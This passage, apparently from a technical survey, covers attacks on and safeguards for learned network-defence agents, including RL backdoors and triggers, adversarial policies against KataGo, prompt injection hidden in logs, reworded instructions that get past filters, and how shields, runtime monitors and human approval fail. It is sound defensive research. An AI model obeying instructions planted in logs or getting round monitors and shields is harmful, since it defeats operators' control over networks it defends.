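With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000. (Zhang and colleagues' original version contains an error and gives 19,802.) All returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. The formula gives a tighter limit only when D is below 0.01. It is a good reason to penalise D in training, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee.

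The penalty seems to help in practice. Fan and colleagues found that it reduced the safety violations caused by their attack, while the adversarial training methods they tested gave inconsistent protection. A designer must decide how heavily to weight the penalty against ordinary performance. Andam and colleagues adjust the weight automatically, raising it when the policy falls short of a robustness target and lowering it otherwise.

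*Adversarial training* exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. Early attempts had limited success. In one cited by Zhang and colleagues, it raised an agent's score under attack in Pong from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, out of a maximum of 21. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead alternates between training the agent and training an attacker that alters its observations. Both approaches rely on real attacks resembling those in training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites research in which agents trained to be robust still failed against other kinds of perturbation.

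Testing whether the training worked takes a lot of computing time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that testing six methods against learned attackers took about 8,292 hours of processor time for each simulated robot, or almost a year on one processor.

A *certified bound* is a proven limit on how far any permitted change, tested or not, can move the network's outputs. Software calculates the highest and lowest value each output can take. Suppose a defender values restoring a server at −4 and waiting at −6, and no permitted change can move either value by more than 0.8. Restoring is then worth at least −4.8 and waiting at most −5.2, so restoring still ranks higher. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to widen the gap between the best and second-best actions, so that reversing their order takes a larger change.

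The proof holds only if the attacker stays within the permitted set. A certificate for one forged alert doesn't cover two, or attacks on anything other than the observations. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, argues that defences tend to counter specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route.

Input checks, such as the detectors described earlier, work only if false data look different from normal data. An attacker who replays normal traffic from the day before during a break-in may get past them.

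Using independent sensors protects the agent only if the attacker can't control them all. An intruder with full control of a host can silence the host's own reports, so it is useful to have a separate device watch the host's traffic. But the designer has to decide what the agent should do when the two disagree. If the agent responds when either sensor raises an alarm, the attacker can provoke a response by forging one alarm, and if it responds only when both do, the attacker can hide by silencing one sensor. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to control two of them to provoke a response or hide. However, sensors that run the same software may share a flaw, and an attacker who exploits it could compromise all three.

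### Poisoned training and backdoors

An attacker who can interfere with training can change the policy itself. For example, the attacker can alter the rewards that pass from the simulator to the learner to make harmful actions look good. A *backdoor* is more dangerous, because a policy that always behaves badly would fail its tests. To create one, the attacker inserts a chosen signal, the *trigger*, into some training episodes and rewards a harmful action whenever the trigger is present. The finished policy behaves normally until the trigger appears.

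*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes two kinds of trigger. One is a pattern in the observation, such as a small patch in an image. The other, introduced by the BackdooRL attack, is a sequence of moves by an opponent. An intruder could perform such a sequence on the network without altering any sensor. *Plan2Cleanse* also describes two attacks from 2025 that don't need a rigged simulator. TrojanentRL tampers with the memory in which the learner stores recent experience, and InfrectroRL edits the weights of a finished policy without training data. The experiments with these triggers used image-based control tasks and two-player games, so they don't establish how well a backdoor would work in a network defender.

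Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one setting of 20 of the 52 bits in a CAGE 2 observation. If every setting were equally likely, a test of 1,000 observations would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A careful attacker would make that chance even smaller by choosing a setting that almost never occurs by accident.

Defences that work while the agent is running also have limits. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), one needs access to the agent's value network, and others handle only one kind of trigger. SHINE works more generally but has to see a complete episode before it can identify the suspicious steps. An episode in the water-plant study lasts 50 minutes, so the attacker might reach the tanks before it ends.

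An organisation can also digitally sign the policy file, which reveals any later change to the weights. A signature doesn't help if the backdoor was already there when the organisation signed the file. To prevent that, the organisation has to control the simulator, the training data and the computers used for training, or trust a supplier who does.

### Forged support data

A meta-learned agent keeps learning after its original training, so an attacker can mislead it without changing its stored policy. In the one-weight example used earlier to explain MAML, the loss is (θ − c)²/2, the starting point is θ = 2, the inner step size is 0.5, and the true task has c = 4. With accurate support data, one step moves θ to 3 and cuts the loss from 2 to 0.5. If the attacker forges support data that indicate c = −2, the gradient is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the step moves θ to 0. The loss on the true task rises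 from 2 to 8, so the agent would have done better not to adapt.

The attacker can cancel the entire benefit of adapting by forging a third of the support data. If a share f of the data is forged, the average gradient moves θ to 3 − 3f, and the loss is then (1 + 3f)²/2. When f is one-third, the loss is 2, the same as before adapting. With more extreme forgeries, a smaller share would be enough.

Limiting the step size reduces the damage. If θ may move by at most 1, honest data still take it to 3, but forged data take it only to 1, where the loss is 4.5 instead of 8. A security team could also test the adapted policy on episodes it trusts and keep the old policy if the new one does worse. This assumes that the attacker can't reach the trusted episodes and that they resemble the new task.

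A related attack corrupts the meta-training itself. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022) tested an attacker who has broken into the training system and can multiply the inner-loop rewards by a number they choose. The attacker sees the current policy and the episodes but needs no knowledge of the simulator. One version of the attack adjusts the multiplier after every update, and another waits until the policy has settled. In a navigation task, the average return after one step of adaptation with unaltered rewards was −10.9 when meta-training was not attacked, −298.8 with the first version and −30.1 with the second. For a simulated running robot, the figures were −63.4, −101.1 and −129.3.

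In one run with the running robot, the multiplier was 0.967. Cutting the inner rewards by about 3% should barely change the inner step, so the amount of harm it did is surprising. The multiplier varied during training, so this value may understate the tampering.

Li and colleagues also found that giving the learner a smaller step size than the attacker defends against the attack. Returns recovered to −11.5 and −63.3, almost the same as without an attack. The learner's step size was a tenth of the attacker's in that test, but people deploying a real learner wouldn't know how quickly its attacker adjusts.

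### Altered and delayed commands

An agent can choose the right action and still fail if an attacker blocks, changes or delays the command. CAMP's developers consider this kind of interference less practical than tampering with sensor data. Robotics researchers usually model it as a physical force. *UACER* (2025), for example, trains simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them, and caps the force so that the policy doesn't collapse.

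Timing is probably the more important problem on a network. Delaying a removal in CAGE 2 by a single step can give the intruder time to take full control, after which the removal fails. CAGE 4 discards commands sent to a busy agent. On a network that did the same, an attacker who could slow down a restoration would also block the commands sent before it finishes.

The defender should therefore check that each action took effect. The confirmation must come from outside the affected machine, because an intruder who controls that machine could falsely report that it was restored.

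### Opponents that exploit one agent

An attacker can make an agent fail by behaving in ways the agent handles badly, without access to its sensors, weights or commands. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to do this against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, which could see it, fell over or lost its way.

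To confirm this explanation, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but its loss rate against the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the original failure, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. The attacker had unlimited games against the victim but no access to its weights, and it trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

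Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker protected it from that blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained another attacker against the retrained runner, and this attacker learned a new way to win, by physically obstructing the runner.

These robots were not especially good at their games, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a much stronger agent can also be beaten this way. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

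The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo wrongly judges to be safe until it is too late. Human experts have learned to win with this *cyclic* attack. KataGo's earlier weakness was passing too soon, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows the attacker winning even after the researchers added a fixed rule against early passing.

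Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. KataGo's developer had added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating training. They also built a new Go program using a Transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against all three programs. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI.

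| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
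| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. None of the defences withstands a newly trained attacker, as Tseng and colleagues conclude, but they did make attacks harder. Extra look-ahead stopped one of the attackers almost completely, reducing its success rate from 81% to 4%.

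Stopping an attacker that doesn't change was much easier. The version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions never lost to the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks with less computing power.

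*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines a Transformer with the older type of network. The original attacker beat the combined network in 23.9% of games and a conventional network of similar depth in 70.4%, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against their program, which is the test that the other defences failed.

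### Attackers trained against network defenders

Network defenders have the same weakness, as Potteiger and colleagues' results suggested when they trained an attacker against CardiffUni. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against four defenders in CAGE 4 and one in another simulator, CyberWheel. A small language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy, and a second model turns the strategy into a program that plays a whole episode. Reinforcement learning then improves the first model based on how well the program did. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary PPO attackers, which choose one action at a time. The table shows the defenders' average returns, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

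| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separate PPO agents (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues report that Trident made the CAGE 4 defenders' returns 628% worse on average, compared with 36% for the PPO attackers. These percentages depend heavily on how well each defender did against the scripted attacker. HMARL4's return fell by 1,301 points (138%), while HMARL3's fell by 717 points (541%). HMARL4's percentage is smaller because it had already done badly against the scripted attacker.

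Against HMARL4, the trained PPO attacker did less harm than the script, so a team that relied on the PPO attacker would have overestimated the defender's safety. In CyberWheel, however, the PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident. Testing with either attacker alone is therefore not a reliable way to measure the worst case.

Even without training, Trident's language model did more harm than the script to all four CAGE 4 defenders, although this comparison leaves out programs that failed to run. The model has only 7 billion weights and dates from 2024, so an attacker with a current model could probably do more harm. Trident's programs learned to stop attacking a machine after repeated failures, which helps them avoid decoys, and to concentrate on machines they already had access to, as a competent human intruder would. Trident needed thousands of episodes against a frozen copy of each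 defender, so preventing attackers from getting copies would make this kind of attack harder. The study didn't retrain the defenders to see how much they could recover.

### Provoking harmful responses

An attacker can also exploit the responses of a defender that works as designed (*response abuse*). If a system locks an account after several failed logins, an outsider who knows the staff's usernames can lock everyone out. If a defender restores any server that looks compromised, an intruder can interrupt a server's work by making it look compromised. The attacker has to know roughly what triggers a response and be able to produce that trigger, which is often easier than breaking in.

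The harm can be large. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, the policy trained without false alerts scored far worse against the guided attacker than doing nothing. Most of the difference must have come from the defender's own responses, although nobody was trying to provoke them.

Response abuse works because the defender's model doesn't account for alerts that an attacker triggers on purpose. In the earlier belief example, two traffic spikes raise the probability of compromise from 0.1 to 0.8 because spikes are much more common on compromised hosts. But if an attacker can cause spikes just as often on clean hosts, the probability should stay at 0.1. A defender that accounted for this would ignore the spikes, and the attacker could then hide a real break-in among them. The defender needs evidence that is hard to produce without compromising the host, such as a changed system file that a separate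 monitor detects.

Designers can look for this weakness by training an attacker that is also rewarded for disruption the defender causes. Potteiger and colleagues left one measure of that disruption, the restoration penalty, out of their attacker's reward.

Attackers may discover the tactic without such a reward. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents took turns attacking and defending the software of a simulated walking robot for eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers were targeting the new defence itself. This was a single run on a simulated robot, so it shows only that this shift can happen.

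A defender can limit the damage by starting with responses that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as collecting more detailed logs, and restoring machines only when the evidence is stronger. Designers can also cap how many machines the agent may reset in a given time.

### Instructions hidden in logs and files

A defender built on a language model reads text that attackers can write. Logs record usernames, file names and web requests, all of which an intruder can choose. If one of them contains an instruction, such as a request to treat a certain machine as safe, the model may follow it as if it came from the operator. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to something it will read. The small policies described earlier don't have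 this weakness, since they receive numbers and choose from a fixed list of actions.

An attacker can get past a filter that searches for malicious text by rewording an instruction until the filter misses it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, automates this process. It rewrites an instruction without changing its meaning and keeps the versions that get past the current defence. If developers retrain the filter on these versions, it repeats the search against the new filter. *AutoDojo* argues that filters are at a disadvantage because the attacker can always adapt to the latest one.

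The two defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to each of the agent's tools may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A tool that blocks a network address could, for example, accept addresses only from the firewall's own records and never from the text of a log entry. A hidden instruction to block the payroll server would then have no effect, however it was worded. AutoDojo ran each test only once, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

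Restricting which sources an agent accepts input from assumes that attackers can't influence those sources. If an attacker sends hostile traffic that appears to come from a customer's address, the firewall will record that address, and the agent may block the customer even though its input contained no hidden instructions.

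## Limiting what the agent can do

Better training, input checks and restrictions on sources make harmful actions less likely, but an agent can still choose one. Designers can limit the damage by training the policy to keep total disruption within a set limit, placing software between the policy and the network to block or replace certain actions, or reserving some decisions for a person. A limit learned in training may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Blocking software works whatever the policy proposes, but it enforces only the rules someone wrote down. A person can notice a harm that no rule covers, but may need minutes to do so.

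### Training within a budget

A penalty in the reward forces designers to decide how many points a restoration should lose. They may find it easier to say how many restorations the organisation can tolerate. A *constrained Markov decision process* puts the problem in those terms. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

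R is the average return, C is the average total cost per episode, and B is the budget. The usual method combines them in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − B)

The *multiplier* λ works as a price for each unit of cost. At a fixed price, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ per unit. The difference is that training also adjusts the price. After each batch of episodes with an average cost of Ĉ, the multiplier changes to

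λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − B))

where η is a small step size. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applied this method to CAGE 4, with η at 0.01 and a budget of 50 restorations per episode. If a batch averages 350 restorations, the price rises by 0.01 × 300 = 3 points, so a restoration has to bring in 3 more points than before to be worthwhile. If a later batch averages 30, the price falls by 0.2. If no policy can meet the budget, the price keeps rising.

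*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* explains that, with a single constraint, the best policy for such a problem can be a random mixture of two policies. Suppose the budget is an average of 50 restored machines per episode, and one policy restores 80 machines per episode while another restores 40. A defender that picks the first policy with probability one quarter and the second otherwise meets the budget on average, but exceeds 50 in about a quarter of episodes.

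### What an average misses

A limit on the average penalty can also permit rare disasters. If an outage carries a penalty of 100 and nothing else is penalized, a policy with a 1% chance of an outage per episode has an expected penalty of 1 per episode. It satisfies a limit of 1 but causes about ten outages in 1,000 episodes.

Designers can instead limit the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Those episodes include all the outages, so their average cost is 20, and a limit of 1 would rule the policy out. Designers can also set a hard cap for every episode. In Osei's cleaning task, the dirt that seems to be gone exceeds the dirt disposed of by the number of pieces the robot hid or was still carrying at the end. Capping that number at K would keep the difference at or below K. Osei's experiment used only a fixed penalty, which doesn't guarantee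 this.

Silva's results show how misleading an average can be. Five defender agents shared the budget over 500 steps. Both constrained teams combined the learned penalty with software that blocks restorations once the budget is used up. The second team also had a filter that ranks actions by predicted risk, and extra training signals for bad episodes.

| Defender | Average return | Restorations per episode | Episodes over budget |
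|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Simple alert rule | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| Unconstrained team | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Constrained team | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Constrained team with risk screen | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The last team averaged fewer than 50 restorations but went over budget in about one episode in seven. The blocking software should prevent this. It probably fails because it checks the budget before each step, and all five agents can then restore a machine in the same step. A central counter that allows restorations one at a time would prevent this.

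The constrained team cut restorations by 96%, but its return was slightly worse than that of a team that did nothing. Silva is right that an organisation can't deploy a policy that breaks its budget in every episode, but doing nothing also keeps to the budget. The experiment shows that training and blocking can control disruption, but not whether a useful defender can work within this budget. Silva's agents trained for only 200 episodes in each main run, and even the unconstrained team scored far below KEEP's −187 in the same simulator. A better-trained defender might need fewer restorations and lose less from the limit.

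### How a shield works

A shield checks each action before it reaches the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) developed a way to compute shields automatically from a written rule. A shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, so designers can retrain or replace the policy and keep the same shield. It does depend on the rule and on a model of the system it protects, so a change to either may require a new one. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, built a shield for a simulated network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker can spread along the network's links and can take machines it holds offline. The method has four steps:

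1. State the rule. Here, the intruder must never hold or disable the database and the backup server at the same time, and at least three machines must stay connected and running.
2. Model the consequences. Each machine has five possible conditions. Together with whose turn it is and a record of the rule and the attacker's past actions, this gives 150,000 positions. The model specifies where every move leads.
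3. Compute the permitted actions. First mark every position that breaks the rule as lost. Then add positions where the attacker is to move and at least one move leads to a lost position, and positions where the defender is to move and every move does. Repeat until nothing changes. After four rounds, 23,730 positions remained safe. The defender may take any action that leads to one of them.
4. Replace a forbidden action. If the policy proposes one, the shield substitutes a permitted action.

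If a value-based learner chooses a forbidden action, a shield can replace it with the permitted action that has the highest value, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A designer can also remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this a pre-shield and calls a correction after the choice a post-shield.

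The third step catches actions that look harmless at first. Suppose the web server is isolated, the attacker holds the gateway, and the other three machines are clean. If the defender isolates the workstation, three machines are still running, so the rule holds. But the attacker can then take the gateway offline, leaving only two. The shield therefore blocks isolating the workstation. It allows isolating the gateway, which leaves the attacker no machine to attack from.

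On average, the shield allowed the defender 72% of its 25 actions. Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender within these limits. The rule held throughout, but the share of clean machines averaged only 54%. Removing one forgotten remote-access link raised that share to 81%, and adding many links lowered it to 23%, although a safe defence existed in all three networks. A shield guarantees only its rule, so designers still need to measure how well the defender performs within it.

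### What the guarantee depends on

The example also shows how a shield can fail. If the monitoring software misses the break-in on the gateway, the shield treats the gateway as clean and lets the defender isolate the workstation. The attacker then breaks the rule with one move. Hsain and Almuhammadi's method assumes that the defender sees the true state and that every action has only one possible result, and neither is true of a real network.

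The guarantee also covers only the modelled attacker, who could take machines offline at most twice. Without that limit, a safe defence still existed, but the share of permitted actions fell from 72% to 46%. Against the stronger attacker, the first shield could therefore allow actions that are not guaranteed to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for a model shielding's main downside, and argues that a model is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the situation.

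Large networks are also hard to model. A model that tracked the same information for the 13 machines of CAGE 2 would have about 59 billion possible states. Designers of larger shields therefore have to simplify the model, for instance by grouping similar machines, and each simplification could introduce another error.

When outcomes are uncertain, a *probabilistic shield* permits an action if the estimated risk of breaking the rule is below a threshold. In tests on small simulated worlds, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that thresholds of 1% and 0.1% left only a few violations. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept breaking the rule throughout training. A shield can also learn its model from data, but to improve the model, the agent has to try actions the shield would exclude. This trades safety for exploration, which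 is a bad idea on a live network.

### Handing over to a backup controller

*Runtime assurance* needs a less complete list of consequences. Engineers verify a simple backup controller, and a monitor hands it control just before it would be too late for the backup to keep the system safe.

For example, a tank overflows above 100 cm, an open valve raises the water by 5 cm per step, and the backup controller needs two steps to close the valve. If the learned controller leaves the valve open for one more step, the backup can stop the water 15 cm above its present level. The monitor can therefore let the learned controller act up to 85 cm and switch to the backup above that. If the valve has worn and now takes three steps to close, the water can reach 105 cm. If an intruder makes the sensor read 15 cm too low, the monitor doesn't switch until the water has passed 100 cm. The guarantee depends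 on the backup, the model and the sensor all working as expected.

Network defence has no obvious backup of this kind. Closing a valve or flying an aircraft level can be a safe fallback, but a network defender that stops acting leaves the intruder free, and one that isolates every machine causes an outage. The organisation's existing playbook may be the best candidate, if someone has checked what it does under attack.

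A monitor can also change what the agent learns. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced speed limits. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO and one type of monitor succeeded, with the monitor on and off.

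| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Pendulum | Either | 100% | 100% |

In two dimensions, many agents came to rely on the monitor. An agent that approaches too fast never experiences a crash, because the monitor slows it down first. Hamilton and colleagues found that this dependence varied with the random seed and was less likely when interventions were penalized. Agents trained without a monitor but penalized for breaking the limits were consistently among the best. But they broke the limits while learning, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on real equipment.

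*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises updating an agent's value estimates from the action that was executed, not the unsafe one the agent proposed. This keeps the training record accurate but may not stop the agent from depending on the monitor. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained on the corrected actions also did worse when the monitor was turned off.

Monitoring doesn't always lower performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), simulated controllers trained without a monitor earned less reward and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps. In one variant, however, the monitor replaced the pendulum policy's action with the backup's in 81% of steps. Testers should report this override rate alongside the score, and also test the agent with the monitor off in case the monitor fails.

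### The X-62A flight tests

The US military has tested learned agents within safety limits on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that software can fly it. According to DARPA (2023), four teams supplied agents for the first tests, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

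According to the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the testers started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft passed nose to nose as close as 2,000 feet apart. The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently but never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video reported by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. In May 2024, the Air Force Secretary flew in the aircraft while agents responded to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal.

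This is good evidence that a team can test learned agents in stages without an accident, but weaker evidence about how often a pilot would need to intervene. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

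The conditions were also favourable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A didn't use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a similarly cautious plan for a related flight test of a neural controller, with scenarios set in advance, extra distance in which a safety pilot could recover, and no adversary.

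Researchers have tested the safety software separately. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the X-62A in September 2024 with a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some where pilots tried to break the limits. Because a person was flying, the flights didn't test a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied such a filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

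### Limits for networks and plants

Hicks and colleagues advise designers to specify the assets to protect, the operational requirements and the defender's constraints before building anything. Designers can then turn that specification into limits that the network enforces, whatever the policy proposes. Each limit also has a drawback, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

| Limit | Example | Drawback |
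|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account can restart a server but can't delete its backups | Some incidents need a person with wider access |
| Protected assets | Only a person can restore the operational server or reset a tank's controller | The response is slower where damage is worst |
| Cap on resets | No more than four an hour | An attacker can use up the allowance |
| Reversible actions first | The agent blocks a connection, or copies a disk before restoring the machine | The intruder may keep some access for longer |
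| Expiry times | A block ends after 30 minutes unless someone renews it | A patient intruder can wait |
| Stop control | An operator can revoke the agent's access at once | The network loses its automatic defence |

Least privilege matters most if an intruder takes over the software that carries out the agent's commands. That software may hold an administrator's password for every machine, even if the policy can choose from only seven actions. Using a separate account for each type of action would limit what the intruder gains.

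An attacker can use response abuse to exhaust a cap. Silva's agents get 50 restorations per episode, so an attacker who provoked all 50 early could then break in unopposed. An allowance that refills every hour shortens the time the agent can't restore anything, and the designer can reserve part of the allowance for critical servers. The agent should also alert a person when it reaches the cap.

Each disruptive action needs its own cap. Silva also tested a screen that predicts whether an action is likely to push the team over a budget later. With the screen, 5% of 100 episodes went over the restoration budget, compared with 13.8% for the same policy without it. But the screened team averaged 105 firewall changes per episode, against a budget of 20.

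Expiry times on the agent's actions limit the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. If the agent wrongly isolates a machine overnight, a 30-minute expiry cuts the interruption from eight hours to half an hour. In an industrial plant, designers should check that the expiry is safe, since reconnecting a controller mid-process could cause trouble.

A stop control should cut off the agent's access rather than send it a request to stop, because the agent's software may have failed or an intruder may control it. Operators also need to know which of the agent's actions stay in force after it stops. For example, if the agent has isolated 20 machines, they will stay isolated unless someone has written a procedure for reconnecting them.

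### Approval and veto

The strictest form of human oversight is to require a person's approval for every action except waiting. The two learned policies in Nyberg and colleagues' trial acted in 15% and 6% of their decisions, which is 432 and 173 actions a day at one decision every 30 seconds. At five minutes each, reviewing those actions would take 36 and 14 hours a day. Those rates come from a network under attack, so a quiet network might need less review.

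The other limits make approval more practical. If a step in CAGE 4 lasted 30 seconds, Silva's unconstrained team would propose about 85 restorations an hour, which would take seven hours to review. The constrained team would propose about four, which would take less than 20 minutes.

Asking a person only when the agent is unsure could reduce the load further. Silva included this check but set its confidence threshold to zero. Confidence can't fall below zero, so the agent never asked a person, and the test provides no evidence about human review.

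With a *veto*, the action goes ahead unless a person objects in time, so the agent can still act when nobody is available. But if checking takes five minutes, a one-minute window gives no real protection, and a five-minute window delays the action as long as approval would. For actions that are easy to undo, the agent can act at once and let a person reverse them later.

Approval in advance is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, W the harm from a wrong action, and D the harm from delaying a right one. If the reviewer never rejects a right proposal, approval is worthwhile when

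(1 − p)cW > pD

If p is 0.9, c is 0.8 and W is 20, the left side is 1.6, so approval is worthwhile if the loss from a delay is less than about 1.8. If the reviewer catches only 20% of wrong proposals, that limit falls to about 0.44.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, lowers c. Approval could then add delay and catch little. None of the network-defence trials described so far measured automation bias. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, people defended the network themselves rather than reviewing an agent's proposals.

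A security team can measure c directly by adding proposals it knows are wrong to the queue, blocked from taking effect even if approved. If reviewers reject all 30 of 30 such proposals, the team can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of wrong proposals of that kind. Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, so the team should not announce when it is running the test.

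Fast attacks can succeed while an agent waits for a person to review its action. In CAGE 2, a delay of a single step can make a removal fail, so a five-minute review would make removal nearly useless. But the automated attacker in Nyberg and colleagues' trial needed about two hours to reach its goals unopposed, and a five-minute review would take only about 4% of that time. Whether to wait depends on the action as well as the attack. An agent could immediately block a suspicious connection for a set time, while a person decides whether to restore the server behind it.

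An attacker can also lengthen the delay by provoking needless proposals. If a reviewer needs five minutes per proposal, 24 needless ones make the next genuine proposal wait two hours. Sorting the queue by the importance of the machine helps only if the attacker can't trigger alerts on important machines.

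## Putting the agent into operation and updating it

An organisation can start a new agent with no authority and give it more as evidence accumulates. The table shows one way to do this in four stages. The organisation should set the pass marks before each stage begins, because a team that has spent months on an agent will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Signs that should send it back |
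|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes responses to past incidents | It proposes nothing forbidden, and reviewers accept most of its departures from what analysts did | Forbidden proposals, or proposals that rely on data a live network lacks |
| Silent running | Receives live alerts and records recommendations that operators don't see | Few needless actions a day, and timely responses to staged attacks | Alerts unlike those in training, or missing and late data |
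| Limited action | Takes reversible actions on a few machines | Less harm than the existing playbook does on similar machines, and every undo works | A failed undo, an outage, or repeated action on one machine |
| Wider authority | Gains one type of action or one group of machines at a time | The same evidence for each addition | More reversals by operators, or an unexplained change in how often it acts |

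In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) replayed 200 closed incidents from a financial company's security team and asked two commercial language models for a response plan for each. The models chose from five actions, such as isolating a host or collecting forensic evidence. A program then checked every plan against written rules and compared it with what the company's analysts had done. It removed 466 actions that lacked required approval, and the corrected plans still covered as many of the analysts' actions as before.

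The replay also showed a problem with relying on instructions, because their effect varied by model. Adding the same written policy to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules far more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A team that had tested the wording on only one of them would have wrongly predicted its effect on the other.

However, agreement with past analysts is a limited test. The records in this study included no restorations, so they can't show when restoring a host would have been right. Replay also can't show how an intruder would have reacted to a different response.

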